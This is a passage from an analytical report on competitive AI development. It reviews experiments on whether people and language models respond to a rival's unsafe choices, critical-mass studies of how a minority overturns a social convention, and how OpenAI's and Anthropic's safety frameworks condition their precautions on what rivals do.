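The rival's last action was the strongest predictor of what a player did next. Using logistic regressions, Fernández Domingos and Han estimated that a rival's Unsafe move raised the log-odds of the player choosing Unsafe next by 0.61 to 0.86, depending on what else the regression included. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then do so 65% to 70% of the time.

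This analysis was exploratory, since the researchers turned to it after their predictions had failed. Random pairing makes the result more credible, because strangers who ignored each other would have little reason to make related choices. The regressions don't include the round number, so some of the association could still come from both players changing their behaviour as the race went on.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a type of regression that also allows each pair its own general tendency towards Unsafe. In that regression, the coefficient for a player who had just played Safe falls to 0.28, which just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). Individual choices were also very noisy. *Humans Are More Diverse*, which reanalysed the data, used five facts about the state of the race to predict each choice. With Safe and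 Unsafe choices weighted equally, its predictions were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This report defines matching as something a leader does, so it matters whether players who were ahead also responded. The table applies the coefficients from the fullest regression to a player who has just played Safe and who would choose Unsafe half the time when level with a Safe rival. Two extra Unsafe rounds give a player a one-step lead.

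| Player's position | Chance of Unsafe if the rival just played Safe | Chance of Unsafe if the rival just played Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 43% | 63% |
| Level | 50% | 65% |
| One step behind | 57% | 66% |

A rival's Unsafe move raises the leader's chance of playing Unsafe by 20 percentage points and the laggard's by 9. The estimates are too imprecise to show that leaders respond more strongly than laggards, but they provide no evidence that being ahead makes a player more likely to stay cautious after a rival plays Unsafe.

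The experiment can't separate matching from imitation, because a Safe player with an Unsafe rival saw the rival both gain ground and earn more in the round. Some players may have switched to Unsafe because they feared losing, and others because it seemed to earn more.

### Falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, by Fernández Domingos and Han, provides weaker evidence for the claim in its title than for the claim that players respond to each other. The effect of position depended on what both players had done in the previous round. The table gives the change in the log-odds of playing Unsafe for each additional step a player is ahead. A negative number means that players who were behind took more risks. One of the two regressions also controls for the player's first choice in the race, a rough measure of habit.

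| Previous round | Without the first choice | With the first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −0.24 | −0.30 |
| Only the rival played Unsafe | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Only the player played Unsafe | +0.21 | +0.17 |
| Both played Unsafe | +0.25 | +0.21 |

Players who were behind were noticeably more inclined to take risks only after both players had chosen Safe, and this effect was significant in one regression (−0.296, p = 0.048) but not in the other (−0.238, p = 0.113). Among players who had just played Unsafe, those further ahead were more likely to play Unsafe again. Because people chose Unsafe 58% of the time, both players chose Safe in only a minority of rounds, probably around a fifth. When Fernández Domingos and Han estimated a single effect of position for all rounds, players further ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe, though the effect was not significant at the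 5% level.

Position in this game is also hard to separate from past choices, because both players start level and only extra Unsafe rounds can put one of them ahead. A habitually careless player therefore tends to be ahead, which could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind. The estimate for players who had both been Safe does grow slightly when the regression allows for habit. On the other hand, a player who is behind has a rival that has been Unsafe more often, so apparent fear of losing could be delayed retaliation.

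For the same reason, little can be concluded from the finding that winners played Unsafe more often than losers, by 16 percentage points in the reanalysis. The player with more Unsafe rounds always wins this race.

Randomly giving one player a head start would help separate these explanations. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that people respond to a rival's carelessness by being careless themselves, but only weak evidence that falling behind makes people careless when the rival has just been careful.

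### Risk-taking in sports and laboratory contests

Weightlifting provides a better test of the effect of position, because an athlete's rank changes during a competition as lifts succeed or fail. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) studied 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and at World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Athletes announce a weight before each attempt. A heavier weight scores more if they lift it, but they are more likely to fail.

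Genakos and Pagliero compared the same athlete at different ranks in the same competition. Athletes in sixth place attempted at least 1.8 kg more than they did in first place, which is half the average increase from one attempt to the next. A simpler method, which doesn't correct for how earlier results affect rank, gives about 0.9 kg. Each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, so 1.8 kg adds only about 2 points to the risk of failure.

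Risk-taking was highest around sixth place and declined below that. Athletes in about 17th place or lower took no more risk than the leader. Athletes also attempted 1.2 kg more than usual when the rival just ahead was close and the one just behind was far away. This fits the strategic models in which a laggard gambles if it is near enough to win and otherwise holds back.

Weightlifters attempted 1.2 kg less when the rival behind them was close and the one ahead was far away. They became more careful when threatened, whereas a threatened leader in the model of Armstrong and colleagues drops its precautions. The two probably differ because a lifter can protect a good position with a safe lift, but an AI developer that takes precautions slows down and lets its rival get closer. Weightlifting is therefore better evidence about laggards who gamble than about leaders who match their risk-taking.

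Other contests give mixed results. *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* (Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach, 2017) studied professional teams that meet in two matches. Theory predicts that teams that are behind before the second match will take more risks because they have little to lose, but the data did not support this. An earlier version of the study, *Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments* (2013), also reported "negligible risk-taking effects". It used the random order of home advantage in football to separate the effect of being behind from differences in ability.

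Laggards may also vary too much for their average behavior to be informative. *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests* (Klein and Schmutzler, 2021) reports a laboratory contest in which people chose how much effort to make. About a quarter of those who were behind chose the lowest possible effort, and most of them were far behind. Almost as many chose the highest, and most of them were close to the leader. Effort is different from risk, but the pattern again suggests that the size of the gap matters more than simply being behind.

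*Risk-taking tournaments* (Nieken and Sliwka, 2010) examines a contest in which two people choose between a safe and a risky strategy and one may start with a lead. In the model, risk-taking depends strongly on the size of the lead and on whether the two players' gambles tend to turn out the same way. Laboratory subjects mostly behaved as the model predicted.

Copying a laggard's gamble protects a leader better when the two gambles tend to turn out the same way. In an invented example, a leader is 10 points ahead, and each contestant may take a gamble that gains or loses 20 points with equal probability. The laggard overtakes the leader half the time if only the laggard gambles, and a quarter of the time if both gamble independently. If both gambles always turn out the same way, the leader is certain to stay ahead by copying. Two AI developers that skip the same test on similar systems might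 be in this position, since a fault in one system would probably be in the other too. The example leaves out the harm that a failed gamble would do.

### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, a team that includes Fernández Domingos and Han had seven language models play the two-player race, each against a copy of itself. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds.

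| Players | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its rival's last move did little to predict its next one. For people and for Claude Sonnet 5, the rival's last move was the most useful predictor. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in nearly every round at a maximum risk of 10% and in almost none at 90%, which is the best joint policy for the two copies at those levels. GPT-5-nano, by contrast, chose Unsafe in 12% to 15% of rounds at every level of risk.

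People's play also varied more than any model's. The researchers sorted the sequences of moves from people and models into eleven common patterns. The human players used all eleven, while every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fit one of two.

In races with three to five players, the researchers looked at how position affected Unsafe play. They also varied the *persona*, a sentence in the model's instructions that describes the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. The figures below are for GPT-5-nano.

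| Persona | First or tied for first | In between | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| Low appetite for risk | 5.9% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| Medium | 40.7% | 38.1% | 32.8% |
| High | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |

Without a persona, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe more often when it was last, which fits the claim about falling behind. With a medium or high appetite for risk, it played Unsafe more often when it was leading. This is probably because, as the researchers explain, Unsafe moves put a player in front. When a model plays Unsafe often, the leaders are mostly the players that have done so most, and they tend to continue.

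Ties may distort the figures in the other direction. If every player in a race has played Safe so far, all of them count as first, which makes leaders look careful. This would matter most when the model seldom plays Unsafe, as is the case without a persona. The difference between 19.7% and 33.1% is therefore weak evidence that being last changes how GPT-5-nano plays.

Position in the race made almost no difference to how often GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe. Without a persona, it did so 83.6% of the time when first and 86.5% when last. The persona mattered far more. When first, the model chose Unsafe 3.3% of the time with a low appetite for risk and 99.3% with a high one. In two-player races, changing the persona from the most cautious to the most daring raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own appetite for risk was almost unrelated to how they played.

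The number of players had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 16.2% of choices with three players, 26.8% with four and 21.9% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83% and 87%. Each combination of model, group size and risk level had only ten races, and adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions.

### Whether the models understood the race

A language model can produce a legal move without working out its effect. The researchers therefore gave one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a comprehension test of 41 questions about the race, asked in several wordings.

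| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Work out the final result | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The model got the rules right but usually failed to keep track of the race. Its share of Unsafe choices also ranged from zero to about a third, depending on the story the researchers used to present the same race. In another test, they replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. The choice of story changed the model's moves when P meant Safe but had no effect when Q meant Safe, although the game was identical. The model again failed the comprehension test, so its moves can't be taken as a considered response to the payoffs.

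Qwen2.5-7B is a small, old model, far weaker than Claude Opus 5, so its mistakes are a poor guide to how well the other models understood the race. The researchers did not give the test to the two models whose behaviour they compared by position. It is therefore unclear whether GPT-5-nano knew that it was last or what it stood to gain by catching up.

Even a model that understood the race perfectly could not stand in for a company. A single sentence of instructions can switch GPT-5.4-nano from almost always choosing Safe to almost always choosing Unsafe, so its choices depend largely on what the experimenter wrote. The game leaves out the managers, investors, staff, customers and laws that shape a company's conduct, as well as communication between rivals and harm to anyone outside the race. The human experiment has most of the same omissions, though its participants had money of their own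 at stake.

Neither experiment tests whether a careless minority can overturn a cautious convention. A two-player race has no majority, and people in the experiment chose Unsafe more than half the time, so there was no general habit of caution to erode. The larger races without personas used copies of a single model, with no careless player among careful ones. A direct test would need a group that had already settled on Safe and a few members who kept playing Unsafe whatever the others did.

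## Experiments on how large a minority overturns a convention

Researchers have tested whether a minority can overturn conventions simpler than caution in an AI race, such as which name to use for a face. They let a group settle on a convention, then see whether a few people who always follow a different one can get the rest to switch. The smallest minority that succeeds is called the *critical mass*.

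### Naming a face

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer randomly paired the members of a group and asked both partners to suggest a name for the same pictured face. Each partner gained 10 cents if the two answers matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Players saw their partner's answer but didn't know who the partner was or how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name.

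Confederates of the researchers then began entering a different name and kept doing so whatever the others did. In five groups they made up at most 21% of the members, and all five attempts failed. On average, 6% of the ordinary players in those groups were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups the confederates made up 25% to 31% of the members, and at least 72% of the ordinary players adopted the new name. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

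The old name was still the better choice when people began to abandon it. In a group of 24 with six confederates, an ordinary player who keeps the old name matches 17 of 23 partners and gains about 4.8 cents per round. A confederate matches only five and loses about 5.7 cents. The new name pays better only once about half the group uses it, but it can spread earlier because people judge from a small sample of recent interactions. In Centola and colleagues' model, each person uses the name they heard most often in their last 12 interactions, a rule that correctly predicts about 80% of the choices. A few people happen to hear the new name from most of their recent partners and switch, so others then hear it more often.

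A short calculation shows where this process runs away. Let z be the committed share of the group and y the share of all answers that use the new name. Then

y = z + (1 − z)F(y),

where F(y) is the probability that the new name makes up most of 12 random answers, with a coin toss to settle ties. When z is 20%, fewer than 2% of the ordinary players use the new name at any time. When z is 24%, about 7% do. Above about 24.2%, the new name keeps spreading until everyone uses it. The researchers' simulations of large populations give the same figure.

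The old name is harder to displace when people remember more interactions, because a larger sample is less likely to mislead them. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), the critical mass is a little over 10% if people remember four interactions and 40% if they remember 100. Group size hardly changes the critical mass, though chance matters more in small groups. Over 45 interactions per person, the experiment's average length, a minority of 20% to 30% may succeed or fail. Centola and colleagues don't expect the critical mass to be 25% for conventions in general.

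### When people prefer the alternative

The two names in that experiment were equally good, but Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied a convention that people gradually come to dislike. They divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, most with 20 members, who met in random pairs and chose between blue and green. Everyone earned more from blue at first, and every group whose results appear below settled on it. Over time, one member after another began to earn more from green. But partners who chose different colours paid a penalty that grew with the number of people choosing the other colour, so the first to switch paid the most.

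Let b be the gain from choosing the colour one prefers and p the largest penalty. If a share f of the group chooses green, choosing green costs p(1 − 2f) more in expected penalties than choosing blue. A person who prefers green therefore gains by choosing it once f exceeds

f* = 1/2 − b/(2p).

This corresponds to the invasion threshold. The researchers planted no confederates, so volunteers had to bring the group to f* at their own expense.

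| b/p | Threshold f* | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| 0.40 | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| 0.54 | 23% | 5 of 6 |

*Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the researchers' own summary on VoxEU, reports that when the threshold was 43%, no more than a fifth of any group ever chose green. In their model, groups fail to switch when the threshold is above about 35%, because too few people volunteer to switch early. The people who did volunteer tended to tolerate risk and dislike conformity, and most of them would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue.

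Expectations mattered as well as payoffs. With the threshold still at 43%, five of six groups switched after a poll of their members' preferences, and four of six switched when the instructions described what people in other groups had come to prefer. Faster news of what others were choosing helped only one of six groups and reduced the number of attempts, probably because volunteers saw how few had joined them.

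The payoffs in the simplified early-regime race have the same form, with the invasion threshold in place of f*. A threshold of 35% corresponds to a disaster probability p_r of about 0.74. But Andreoni and colleagues' volunteers could expect everyone to gain once the whole group had switched, whereas a general switch to Unsafe in the race's dilemma zone leaves every developer worse off. The first switch would therefore probably have to come from a developer that gains by switching alone, such as a laggard.

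### Language models in the naming game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) replaced the people with copies of a language model. In most tests, 24 copies met in random pairs, and each pair tried to choose the same letter, Q or M. Each copy first saw a record of its last five interactions. The researchers filled every record with one letter, then added agents that always chose the other.

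The critical mass ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Both letters had the same payoff, and the models showed no significant preference between them before their first move, but they developed one as they played. After one history of two failed matches, copies of Llama 3.1 chose M 85% of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, they chose Q only 45% of the time. Groups of this model even abandoned Q for M without any committed agents. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but the results do show that two conventions with equal payoffs can differ greatly in how easily a minority overturns them.

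Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) pointed out that when the models were asked about the game, their answers described a single opponent. They also argued that a model reproducing a memorised outcome would have kept using the established letter instead of switching to the minority's. The second argument is stronger here, although a model that had only learned to repeat its partners' choices would also switch.

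### From names to safety tests

Skipping a safety test saves time and money, whereas using an unusual name brings no benefit in itself, so caution should be easier to overturn than a naming convention. In Centola and colleagues' simulations, the critical mass falls below 10% if the new name has twice the payoff of the old one. If the old name has twice the payoff, the calculation above gives about 43%. Which case is closer to AI development depends on how a developer weighs the gain from speed against the risk of disaster.

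We can apply the same calculation to the early-regime race with s = 1.5. Suppose developers in a large population know the payoffs but estimate the share of Unsafe rivals from their last 12 races.

| Disaster probability p_r | Invasion threshold | Critical mass with a memory of 12 races |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 18% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 40% | 14% |
| 0.80 | 57% | 29% |
| 0.90 | 82% | 60% |

A stubborn minority far below the invasion threshold could therefore break the convention, but only because some developers would overestimate how common carelessness was. Five leading developers that follow each other's releases closely are less likely to make that mistake. For them, the invasion threshold is probably the better estimate of how large the minority must be, provided that they can tell whether a rival has run its tests.

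*Public goods games* more closely resemble the temptation to skip tests. Each player decides how much to contribute to a common fund that benefits everyone, but earns more by contributing nothing. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) planted players who always gave everything or always gave nothing. People reduced their contributions in response to ungenerous neighbours about as readily as they raised them in response to generous ones. In *One bad apple?* (2015), selfish players also led conditional cooperators to give less, and the effect grew with the number of selfish players. These results support the idea that carelessness can spread, but they can't be used to locate a tipping point, because a convention of contributing isn't stable when each player always earns more by giving nothing.

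A fall in a group's average may also come entirely from the planted players. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) reports a cooperation rate for GPT-5.5 in a repeated prisoner's dilemma of 95.4% without persistent defectors and 83.0% with them. The rate includes the defectors' own moves, so if they made up 13% of the players, it would have fallen this far even if nobody else had changed.

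Confederates also differ from laggards because they ignore their losses. An ordinary player who lost 5.7 cents a round would soon give up the new name, and a laggard might likewise return to caution if carelessness brought no advantage. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, observed something like this among five language models in a public goods game. Qwen Plus contributed nothing when it played with copies of itself and could not communicate. When it could exchange messages with four copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, cooperation stayed at 99.5% for all 20 rounds, although any contribution above zero counted as cooperation. In mixed groups that contained both Qwen and Grok 3, both models drifted towards contributing nothing.

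Seyedin and colleagues mainly show whether the majority could reform the defectors. Their results are weaker evidence on whether defectors make the others less cooperative, and so on whether a cautious group of five can withstand one careless member but not two. Cooperation fell by at most 19.5 percentage points when the researchers removed a manager who could punish free-riders. Two of the five members could lower it by 40 points by contributing nothing, even if the other three contributed as much as before.

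*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) describes a newcomer with more ordinary motives. Four copies of GPT-4o shared a resource, such as a fishery, for three months before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit. The share of runs in which the resource lasted the full year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In one run the newcomer took a great deal at first, then took less after the others discussed this with it. The newcomer's own harvest may account for much of the damage, so the fall isn't clear evidence that the others copied it.

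Percentages are hard to apply to so few firms. One developer in five is 20% of the population and two are 40%, so a critical mass of 25% would lie between them. By the earlier calculations for five firms, one Unsafe firm is enough at a p_r of 0.7. Andreoni and colleagues also found that three of six smaller groups switched at the 43% threshold, while none of the six larger groups did under otherwise identical conditions. However, having few interactions makes a switch harder. In Centola and colleagues' simulations of 1,000 people, even a committed half of the population couldn't convert everyone else within 20 interactions per person. Developers that make only a few major release decisions a year would take years to reach that number.

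The members of a naming group also have equal influence, unlike AI developers. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed different language models in naming games, and the stronger model's convention took over. If firms behaved similarly, a careless leader would be more dangerous than an equally careless laggard.

Angelovski, Di Cagno and colleagues (2018), in *Does Heterogeneity Spoil the Basket?*, provide the closest human counterpart to a laggard. Eight people sat in a virtual ring, and each shared one fund with the neighbour on either side. In some groups, two of the eight got less back from every contribution, so they had less reason to cooperate. These two gave less, and contributions across the ring averaged 2.86 out of 9, compared with 3.48 in rings where everyone got the same return. The researchers conclude that the low contributions spread from neighbour to neighbour. Unlike confederates,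 these players were free to choose, and their weaker incentives were enough to start the decline. But they weren't racing to catch up with a leader.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would put five players in one race and first let them settle on Safe, with payoffs that make that convention stable. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, a single Unsafe round could win the whole prize, so a longer race, or a prize divided according to progress, would work better. The researchers would then give randomly chosen players a head start and have one player choose Unsafe in every round.

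The planted player could start behind, level or ahead, and comparing these three versions would separate the effect of carelessness from that of position. A fourth version, in which the planted player always chose Safe, would show whether merely adding a newcomer disturbs the group. This control matters because *Group (Re-)formation in Public Good Games* (Grund, Harbring and Thommes, 2016) found that groups cooperated less after a single stranger joined, apparently because the established members suspected the newcomer of being a "bad apple". Other versions could plant two Unsafe players, or replace the planted player with a real laggard that keeps its own winnings.

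The main outcome should be how often the other four choose Unsafe, with leaders counted separately. Switching the planted player to Safe later would help separate matching from imitation, because leaders that had only been matching it should switch back too. Hiding the players' earnings in half the groups would help show how much of the change came from copying success. Making disasters harm everyone in some groups would test the effect of shared risk.

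Such an experiment would need many more groups than the ten in Centola and colleagues' study. If caution collapsed in 20% of the control groups and 50% of those with an Unsafe player, the researchers would need about 40 groups of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With four real players per group, a single comparison would require about 320 people. A pilot with language models as players would be cheaper, but the models would first have to pass a comprehension test on the race, and each group should mix different models so that its members don't all react in the same way.

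## What developers' safety policies say about less careful rivals

No experiment has put a careless laggard into a race among cautious leaders, but some leading developers have said how they would respond to such a rival. They said so in *frontier safety frameworks*, voluntary policies in which a company lists the dangerous abilities it looks for in its models and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Parts of these policies resemble the conditional strategies in the race models, because they make a developer's precautions depend on what its rivals do. The policies are evidence of what companies are willing to promise, which may differ from what they do.

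### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. If a model reaches the High level in one of these areas, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the next level, Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

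OpenAI may lower these requirements if another frontier developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the policy, gives four conditions:

1. OpenAI rigorously confirms that the situation has changed.
2. It publicly acknowledges that it is making an adjustment.
3. It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
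4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The full policy also requires OpenAI to share information that supports the last claim. It applies even if a rival develops such a system without releasing it, which would be much harder for OpenAI to confirm than a release.

OpenAI's clause is a milder version of Conditionally Safe, which drops all precautions in the round after a rival does. OpenAI would respond only after an investigation and would drop only some of its safeguards. It might not respond at all, because the clause permits a response but doesn't require one. The clause is therefore less likely to spread one developer's carelessness to the others. It is also a weaker deterrent, because a rival can't be sure that cutting corners would lead to a response. Unlike Conditionally Safe, the clause has no rule for restoring the safeguards if the rival improves.

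Much depends on what counts as a meaningful increase in risk, because a limit on the risk each company adds doesn't limit their combined increase. Suppose a laggard's unprotected model creates a 10% chance of a severe attack in a given year, and each leader that relaxes its safeguards adds an independent 2% chance. The first leader to relax raises the total from 10% to 11.8%, which it might regard as small. If four leaders do so one after another, the total reaches 17%, although each adds less than two percentage points.

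Rivals can also affect OpenAI's ordinary release decisions. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that recommends whether to release a model, considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient. The four conditions don't apply to this judgement, so a careless rival could make OpenAI more willing to release a model even if OpenAI makes no formal adjustment.

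An outsider might struggle to notice either kind of change if the original standard is vague. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the policy doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI was still using the framework in 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on legal compliance and described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company used the framework in August to tighten controls on an unreleased model.

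### The promise that Anthropic dropped

An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a stricter rule. Anthropic promised to restrict both the release of models and the training of stronger ones if it couldn't show that the required safeguards were in place. It would first try temporary measures. If those weren't enough, it would withdraw the model or, where theft was the concern, delete the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause that Anthropic made in the policy's first version, in 2023.

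Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in February 2026, removed the company's commitment to pause dangerous AI development. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The introduction to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

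Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic will maintain or improve its existing protections against the use of its models to make known biological and chemical weapons. For AI that could automate research, the policy recommends that developers be able to make a strong argument that even the best-resourced states couldn't steal or misuse their models. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting such recommendations alone. Version 3.0 therefore removed a promise about what Anthropic would do if future models needed safeguards it couldn't provide, but didn't remove a safeguard already in use.

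### When Anthropic would still wait

Three commitments in Appendix A of the policy depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models. Anthropic considers a model highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research is doubling the rate of AI progress.

If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

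Anthropic may not be clearly ahead but may have strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument. In that case, it must match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and here too it must delay if necessary.

The third commitment applies to improvements of any kind. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a significantly better safety measure, and it could adopt a similar one at comparable or lower cost, it must make a significant effort to match the competitor. It doesn't have to delay anything in the meantime.

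Neither of the first two commitments covers a close race in which one rival is careless. The second stops applying if even one relevant competitor can't show that it is careful. This resembles a Conditionally Safe developer in a group, which stays Safe only if everyone else was Safe in the previous round. Because Anthropic needs strong evidence that every relevant competitor is careful, a careful competitor that keeps its methods secret has the same effect as a careless one.

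Anthropic may still choose to wait. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it was free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate, and in November it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But a rival can't predict from Appendix A how Anthropic would act in a close race.

| Rule | What ends the stricter standard | How far the developer may fall back | Who checks the facts |
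|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionally Safe, in the models | a rival's Unsafe move | to no precautions | the developer, which sees every move |
| OpenAI's clause | a rival's dangerous system without comparable safeguards | to just above the rival's level | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, clearly ahead | the loss of a significant lead | to its own company plan | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, among careful rivals | a lack of strong evidence about any relevant rival | to its own company plan | Anthropic |

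The commitment that applies when Anthropic is clearly ahead resembles the leader's behaviour in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Even a careful laggard can end this commitment just by catching up. But if a big lead makes a leader harder to slow down, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Anthropic has promised to wait when it would lose the most by waiting.

### Who decides whether a rival is careless

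Both companies judge their rivals' safety themselves. Anthropic's risk reports normally need approval from only the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. When comparisons with rivals play a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The report must then explain how rivals' abilities and safeguards compare with Anthropic's, and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These rules make it harder to use a rival as an excuse, but they don't give Anthropic any more information about what the rival is doing.

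Judging a rival would probably be difficult, since experts can disagree even about a company's own models. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 put the acceleration of its progress at less than a factor of two, the threshold at which its models would count as highly capable. METR examined private data and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold in July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold. A competitor with access only to published information would have far less evidence.

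On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't think its newest model had met the threshold. Anthropic's first commitment may therefore be close to applying. But that commitment also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and such evidence seems unlikely while several companies are releasing models of similar ability. Version 3.4 of the policy still appears to have been current then, since the latest entry on the company's policy page was the August risk report.

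### Falling back before a rival has acted

OpenAI's policy allows it to lower its safeguards only after a rival has built or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because it expected that rivals might one day force it to do so. No rival had yet done what Anthropic feared, so Anthropic was not, strictly speaking, matching a rival.

A rule triggered by what rivals do gives them some control over the outcome. OpenAI has no grounds for using its clause as long as rivals keep comparable safeguards. But a developer that acts on its own forecast of rivals' behavior may relax its safeguards even if those rivals would have stayed careful. Forecasts of carelessness can then be self-fulfilling, as they can in the middle range of hazards in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

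There is also a case for acting early. A developer that waits for proof may lose its lead before it can respond, and it might have to rewrite its policy when commercial pressure is strongest. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it said it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the levels that called for the hardest safeguards.

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who advocated the change, had earlier suggested a rule between these two. Commenters quoted it beneath the LessWrong copy of his essay on version 3.0. Under this "escape clause", a company could stop following its commitments if a developer that didn't follow them was close to building more capable models. The company could do so before the rival released anything, but it would need evidence about that particular rival instead of a general expectation. One laggard's conduct could still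 harm a careful leader's other rivals, since the leader would drop its commitments towards everyone.

Other developers have left themselves similar room. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, reserved the highest risk level for models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model might fall below that level because a rival had already released an equally dangerous one. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

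### A broken promise or a collective-action problem

Critics saw version 3.0 as a broken promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Odysseus was bound to the mast. Another argued that people had made career decisions because of the promise, expecting Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more but not to remove the rule that it would stop if those safeguards were inadequate.

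In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have taken the policy for a binding promise. In the comments, he said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what and who had relied on it. He also argued that such policies were always supposed to work by building support for regulation, and that a single company's voluntary pause was never the main aim.

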